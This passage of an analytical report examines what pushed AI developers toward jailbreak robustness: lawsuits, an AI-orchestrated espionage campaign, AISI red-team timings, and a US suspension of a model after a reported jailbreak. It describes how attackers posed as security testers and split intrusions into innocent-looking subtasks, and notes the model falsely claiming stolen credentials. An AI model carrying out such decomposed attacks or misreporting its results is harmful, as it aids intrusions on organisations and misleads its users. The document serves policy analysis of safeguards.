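How far that encourages jailbreak robustness depends on whether courts accept OpenAI's defence. To use invented figures, suppose a company expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for harm caused after users bypass its safeguards, and could halve the number of these cases by spending $10 million. If courts hold the company responsible for safeguards that are too easy to bypass, the spending saves it $25 million in damages. If courts decide that a bypass is always the user's fault, the company pays no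 damages in these cases and saves nothing by making bypasses harder, so it would do better to keep good records of its warnings.

Some plaintiffs argue that OpenAI already knows how to set firmer limits. The Raines allege in their complaint that the company used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died after reducing her medication, made a similar argument in October 2026. OpenAI's published rules don't let users override its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but give less authority to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI says Wan used a model it has since withdrawn, and no court has ruled on the claims.

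The comparison is a little unfair, because software can match a copied passage against the original, whereas a question about medicine may be sensible. Still, copyright owners are outsiders too, and many can afford lawyers. If fear of their lawsuits produced the firmer rule, legal liability can protect people who aren't customers, as long as they can identify the harm and prove who caused it.

There is less evidence that OpenAI lost customers over the lawsuits. More than a year after the Raines sued, the company said that over 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. But the legal pressure kept growing. OpenAI says a court has combined a number of the mental health cases into one proceeding in California, and Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that eight states have filed their own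 suits.

### Espionage with Claude

The clearest case of a severe, deliberate jailbreak became public only because the developer disclosed it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into computer systems, and it believes the group was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful.

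The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs that looked innocent by themselves, such as checking whether a password worked. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work. The activity was so persistent that it eventually exposed the attackers.

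Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier. These changes address the attackers' method, which is hard to stop with a filter that judges each request separately.

Anthropic publicly disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. It had already banned the accounts and says the investigation also prompted its other improvements, so public outrage can't have started the response. It may have expected the story to come out anyway, since it had notified the authorities and some of the victims. It also had a commercial interest in protecting the kinds of organisations that buy Claude, but it doesn't say whether any victims were customers or any customers complained.

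The disclosure could have been good for business. Anthropic used the report to argue that the abilities that make Claude dangerous also make it valuable for defence, and it advised security teams to try AI. Its sales continued to grow very quickly in 2026. Customers may have been reassured that Anthropic caught the attackers, or may not have cared. If a company expects disclosure to do it little damage, it has less reason to hide attacks and also less reason to fear them.

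### Are safeguards a condition of staying in business?

In August 2026, IBM engineer Jeff Crume said that AI companies had realised there would be "pushback" if they didn't add safeguards. He thinks they see safeguards as "necessary for them to continue their business", according to IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*. IBM sells security software, so it benefits if businesses believe this. Crume was speaking shortly after the US government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, so the pushback he had in mind may have come from officials as much as from customers.

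Grok doesn't fit Crume's view well. Its developer went through two international scandals in seven months and kept selling to the US government. But it had to add some safeguards to keep operating comfortably in Britain, so Crume may be right about a minimum. His colleague Sophie Cunningham, who studies cybercriminals, compares writing rules against attacks to "whack-a-mole" and doubts that companies can ever write enough of them to cover everything attackers will try.

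The opposing view is that scandals prompt quick repairs of visible failures but do little about rare, catastrophic misuse. After Grok's posts about Hitler, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said a proper repair would probably require retraining the model. She said xAI had time only for "Band-Aids", such as filters and changes to the model's instructions, because a new version was due that night (Value The Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*).

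The first responses to all five incidents were fast, and few of them would have troubled someone who wanted help with a weapon.

| Incident | Early response | Timing | Would it hinder someone seeking help with a weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's declaration of love | Shorter conversations | A day after the column | Slightly, until Microsoft relaxed the limit |
| Grok's posts about Hitler | Deletions and a filter for hate speech | Within about a day | No |
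| Grok's sexualised images | Block on undressing real people on X | Nine days after Ofcom contacted X | No |
| Raine lawsuit | Plans to detect distress better | The same day | Not directly, though later work on whole conversations might |
| Espionage with Claude | Bans, then better cyber classifiers | Bans within ten days | Yes for hacking, probably not for biology |

A company can follow a fast first response with slower and more expensive work, as OpenAI did with mental health experts. It can also act before the public notices a problem, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its defences against hacking before telling the public about the campaign. But in each case the company concentrated on the kind of harm that had just occurred. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, an article in IBTimes UK, suggests that even this attention can fade.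 It reports that Wired found such images on Grok months after the promised crackdown, and that xAI then removed the ones Wired had found.

None of the five cases offers good public evidence that employees or investors forced a change. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her departure the day after Grok's posts about Hitler, but she had reportedly planned it for months. Musk also controls his companies tightly enough to ignore many complaints. Employees probably have more influence at Anthropic, where some may have joined because of its safety policy, but they usually argue in private. If they persuade the company, it may fix a weakness before it causes a scandal, and outsiders will have no event to study.

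### Biological weapons and the scandal that hadn't happened

The order of events makes it hard to credit scandals with the defences against biological weapons. Anthropic put its weapons classifiers into its products in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. Nobody had publicly traced a biological attack to a chatbot by then, and the Raine lawsuit, Grok's images and the espionage campaign all came later.

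Executives might still have feared a scandal that hadn't happened. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and would lose half of that if investigators traced a biological attack to its chatbot. If its executives think the chance of this is one in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $250 million a year, and classifiers that prevented four-fifths of such attacks would be worth $200 million. That would pay for a 1% overhead on $10 billion of inference, but not for the roughly 5% that Amodei reported. If they think the chance is one in 100,000, the classifiers would be worth only $2 million a year, and this fear alone wouldn't persuade the company to use them.

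The case for spending therefore depended on a probability that no scandal had helped anyone estimate. Executives had to rely on estimates from people who had studied how models might help with weapons, many of whom worked on safety. Fear of scandal may have persuaded an executive to approve the money, but much of the reason for that fear would still have come from safety researchers.

Fear of a scandal does not seem to be enough to produce excellent defences without a strong safety policy. Google has one of the most valuable reputations in the world to protect, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's executives may have thought an attack less likely, or expected its other businesses to survive a scandal.

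The design of Anthropic's tests is also hard to explain by fear of embarrassment alone. Anthropic paid its largest bounties for answers detailed enough to be useful, and its later tests set a similar standard. A company that mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity would have worried just as much about useless answers, because a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a nerve agent would look terrible even if the chemistry were wrong.

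## How much of the demand came from governments?

Britain and the United States employ people to attack AI companies' safeguards and tell the companies what they find. In June 2026, in response to a reported jailbreak, the US government also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, from every customer for 19 days. Neither government was enforcing a law requiring models to meet a set standard of jailbreak resistance.

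### Attackers on the public payroll

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two sums aren't directly comparable because the newspaper doesn't say how many years the British money covers, but AISI is clearly the larger body.

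AISI spends only part of its money on jailbreaks, since it also studies what models can do and how they influence people. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, so 100 of them would earn at most £14.5 million. Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there, so those companies get free help from people they would otherwise have to pay far more than AISI does.

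AISI reports that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The companies then pay for the repairs, which can easily cost more than the tests. Seven hours of an expert's time costs about £600, at £145,000 for a 1,700-hour working year, while a classifier that fixes what the expert found may have to run on millions of requests.

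AISI has no regulatory power, so it can't force a company to take part or to fix anything. Companies that give it access must already want to find their weaknesses, or at least want to be seen looking for them. Its testing makes their spending more effective but doesn't explain why they began to spend.

### Ten minutes, seven hours, two days

AISI measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak only if the forbidden information it draws out is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading models released six months apart. An already public attack worked on the earlier model, while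 the later one required a new attack.

| Test | Misuse | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models, 2024–2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models, 2024–2025 | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks | About 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | A few hours for single requests, about two days for some multi-step actions |

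The Fable 5 result comes from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. AISI's testers did not get the model to complete a long attack. AISI warned that the test was short, that it had needed to adapt its methods, and that the times don't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

The table can't show whether defences stopped improving after 2025, because attackers improved too. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says this made jailbreaks easier to find. A model that resisted for six hours in April 2026 may therefore have had better defences than one that resisted for seven hours in 2025. AISI's research probably also made robustness more expensive, since companies now have to defend against its technique.

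AISI's figures offer some evidence about who wanted the defences. Davies, who leads its red team, reports that safeguards against biological misuse took five hours of work to break, while those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Unlike a bank, a company following a safety framework that singles out biological weapons has a reason to want protection distributed this way.

AISI also found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It attributes the variation mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences. AISI doesn't see the companies' accounts, but it has tested their safeguards with their cooperation, so its judgement is better informed than most outsiders'.

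### Fable 5 before its launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that protect important software. Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to about 200 organisations because it feared that criminals would use the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

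Robustness had commercial value to Anthropic because it let the company sell the public a model it had been keeping from almost everyone. That value depended on Anthropic's earlier decision that the model was too dangerous to release without better safeguards, since a company that didn't mind the risk could have sold it without waiting for them.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which doesn't give the number. Anthropic also widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, such as an encryption researcher's question that would help defenders more than attackers. A wider margin makes it less likely that a dangerous request gets through, but it frustrates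 customers, as Fable 5's first users soon complained.

In one internal test, an automated attacker tried to complete a short task over 400 turns, and could start again or go back a step whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, so the results are weak evidence about serious attacks. Outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in the public bug bounty and found two jailbreaks, each for a specific task.

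The US government took part in the testing before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government may also have influenced the preparations. Anthropic says it had been working with several departments since about late April on the approach behind an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Anthropic doubled its staff during those talks. It has not said whether officials asked for the increase, and it might have made it anyway to release the model.

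### Nineteen days off the market

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone.

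The government cited national security. CNAS reports that officials described the source of the jailbreak as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. It says researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too. Officials also had some reason to fear the underlying model, Mythos. Techzine, which thinks they overreacted, quotes a claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems for the National Security Agency within hours.

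Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic thought Amazon had got into the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities behind it.

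If those tests are accurate, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and they don't show what the same method could have achieved against harder targets. AISI had needed only about two days to extend its own jailbreak from single requests to some multi-step actions, so officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to check whether someone could extend Amazon's method too.

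That argument doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 lacked many of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, so the jailbreak revealed nothing new about it. Officials may also have worried about foreigners having access to such a capable model at all. If so, better jailbreak robustness would have addressed only part of their concern.

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It accepted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", which makes it less clear how much safety the new classifier added.

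On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026).

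Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for their research. It also began setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and was to pay for all of this itself.

At least some of the caution lasted. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Anthropic says the new safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but still intervened more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

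### An investor's report

The Miami Herald article says Amazon took its findings to the Commerce Department before telling Anthropic. Amazon was Anthropic's largest outside investor. It also sells access to Claude through its cloud service and makes competing models. Anthropic's account says only that the government "became aware of" the report.

Amazon's motives are unclear. The suspension took a product away from Amazon's cloud customers and threatened the value of its investment in Anthropic, so the company had good reasons to stay quiet. It may have considered the danger serious, or felt obliged to tell the government. Competition with Anthropic is another possible motive, although Amazon's Nova models were not the most obvious replacement for Fable 5.

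Whatever Amazon intended, developers now have to consider that a partner may report a weakness to the government. They could respond by inviting partners to test models earlier and fixing problems faster, or by letting fewer outsiders test them. Anthropic, at least publicly, chose to be more open and started a programme through which researchers can send it cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better ways to report jailbreaks. It contrasts the narrow finding about Fable 5 with the many universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for two of four leading models. The contrast shows that a company with excellent robustness can still be the one that loses its product, though it is a little misleading because a jailbreak matters more on a model with unusual hacking abilities.

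### What is it worth to avoid a ban?

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the suspension as the first time a government's intervention had taken a model away from the general public. Until then, a developer might have lost some customers or faced a lawsuit over a jailbreak. Now it could lose its entire market for a product, so a company that cared only about profit had a reason to pay for robustness even if no customer wanted it.

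As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model earns $10 million a day more in profit than the company would make if customers used its older models instead. A 19-day suspension would then cost $190 million. If better safeguards reduce the chance of a suspension from 30% a year to 10%, they are worth $38 million a year. That wouldn't cover classifiers that cost $100 million, which is 1% of a $10 billion inference bill. But if the suspension lasted a year, the company would lose $3.65 billion, and the same safeguards would be worth $730 million.

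The threat of a ban encourages robustness only if officials distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If one of those is enough for a ban, better defences might reduce the chance of a ban only from 30% to 28%. Avoiding a 19-day suspension would then justify spending just $3.8 million a year on those defences, and the company might do better to spend the money on lobbying.

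Companies can also prepare without making jailbreaks any harder. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says developers should consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June without changing its safeguards.

Politics may have affected the risk as well. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to supply a version of its model without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A few months later, another part of the government also punished Anthropic, this time because its restrictions were too easy to bypass. Dario Amodei, who had clashed publicly with the administration, left the June negotiations to colleagues. If the conflict made officials quicker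 to act, a competitor on better terms with them faced less risk from a similar jailbreak.

Other companies did feel some pressure. The government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and WIRED reports that the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to delay recent releases. Investors paid attention too, and a speculative contract tied to Anthropic's value fell about 3.7% on a cryptocurrency exchange when the suspension happened. That would be about $36 billion at the company's recent $965 billion valuation, though such trading is a poor guide to what large shareholders thought.

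### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and no common scale existed for rating it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published an early version in July, with Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) ratings from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

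The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three.

| Score | Zero means | Three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools the attacker already has | Cyberattack abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
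| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or unusual equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scores yet. It plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and refine it, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

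Tom's Hardware calls the Forum's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that one came from the other. They are still very likely connected, because Anthropic helped found the Forum, it had promised to develop a standard with other companies, and both versions include almost the same four questions.

The scale would probably have supported Anthropic if applied to Amazon's jailbreak. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero. Under Anthropic's July draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the finding only informational. The government could have disputed the zero, but it would have had to say what the jailbreak let an attacker do that other models did not.

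Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry and could gain a lasting advantage from them. CNAS proposes a scale with some of the same criteria, but it wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge the danger. Who makes these assessments matters more than how the scores are worded, because a developer facing a ban has a strong incentive to find that its jailbroken model is no better than its competitors'.

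Measuring capability gain against other available tools also means that a jailbreak's score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have scored highly in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

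AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a jailbreak that scores three for capability gain when a model launches could score zero within a year, even if nobody fixes it. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but it also means that poorly protected models from other companies gradually reduce the robustness expected of everyone.

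The Forum's framework covers only cyberattacks, so it couldn't be used to rate a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first strong classifiers were meant to address that danger.

### A duty to publish or a duty to resist?

A law can require a company to publish and follow a safety policy, or it can require the company's models to withstand attack. A developer that promises to block well-known jailbreaks, and does so, meets the first requirement even if an expert with a new jailbreak gets past its safeguards in 10 minutes. To apply the second requirement, a regulator would need a standard, such as 50 hours of resistance to expert attackers, and someone to run the test.

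California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain serious incidents. It doesn't set a standard for how hard their models must be to jailbreak. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. WIRED reports that Illinois will soon require outside auditors to evaluate developers' safety practices, and that the federal government has passed no specific safety requirements.

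Requiring companies to follow their own policies does give their published promises some legal force. If a company promises classifiers of a certain strength in the framework it publishes for California, it can get into legal trouble for running weaker ones. However, this also gives its lawyers a reason to remove precise promises before publication, because a vague commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break.

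The European Union comes closest to imposing a duty to be robust. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them against attack and reduce serious risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. The code sets no number of hours or success rate, so the company first judges what is sufficient.

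| Measure | What it asks of developers | Required jailbreak robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess serious risks and reduce them | "Sufficient", with no number |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | None specified |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Give the government early access, if they choose to | None |

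The American order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention jailbreaks. It directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary arrangement within 60 days. Under that arrangement, developers could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that the relevant section doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

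Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to stop Fable 5, and by July Lutnick was saying that his department had approved its return. In practice, Anthropic had needed permission to sell a model, even though the government had just said it did not intend to require permission. The strongest official demand for robustness in the United States therefore came without a published standard that developers could design their safeguards to meet.

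### Did governments start the spending?

The laws came too late to have directly caused the first strong defences against weapons misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such defences in place by July 2025. The EU finished its code that month, California passed SB 53 in September, and New York's law came later.

Companies could anticipate some of these requirements because drafts of the EU code were circulating while Anthropic worked on its classifiers. METR (2025) wrote a sample company policy based on the third draft before the final version appeared. But expecting to have to publish a safety framework gave a company no legal reason to build defences that could survive thousands of hours of attacks.

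Governments had much more influence on defences against cyberattacks in 2026. The June order clearly caused Anthropic to train another classifier, block more harmless programming requests and commit staff and computing power to joint work with officials. No public evidence shows that it caused the larger effort before the launch. Anthropic had already doubled its safeguards staff and accepted an unusually wide safety margin before the order.

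Some of the governments' concern came from the AI industry and people close to it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who created AISI, traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were advancing faster than they had expected. AISI then recruited from OpenAI and Google. Its co-founder Ian Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining AISI.

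Washington's alarm about Fable 5 had a similar history. Anthropic had spent two months explaining why the public should not have unrestricted access to Mythos. Officials who believed Anthropic had good reason to react strongly when they heard someone had bypassed the safeguards on the public version, even if Anthropic was right that this jailbreak was minor.
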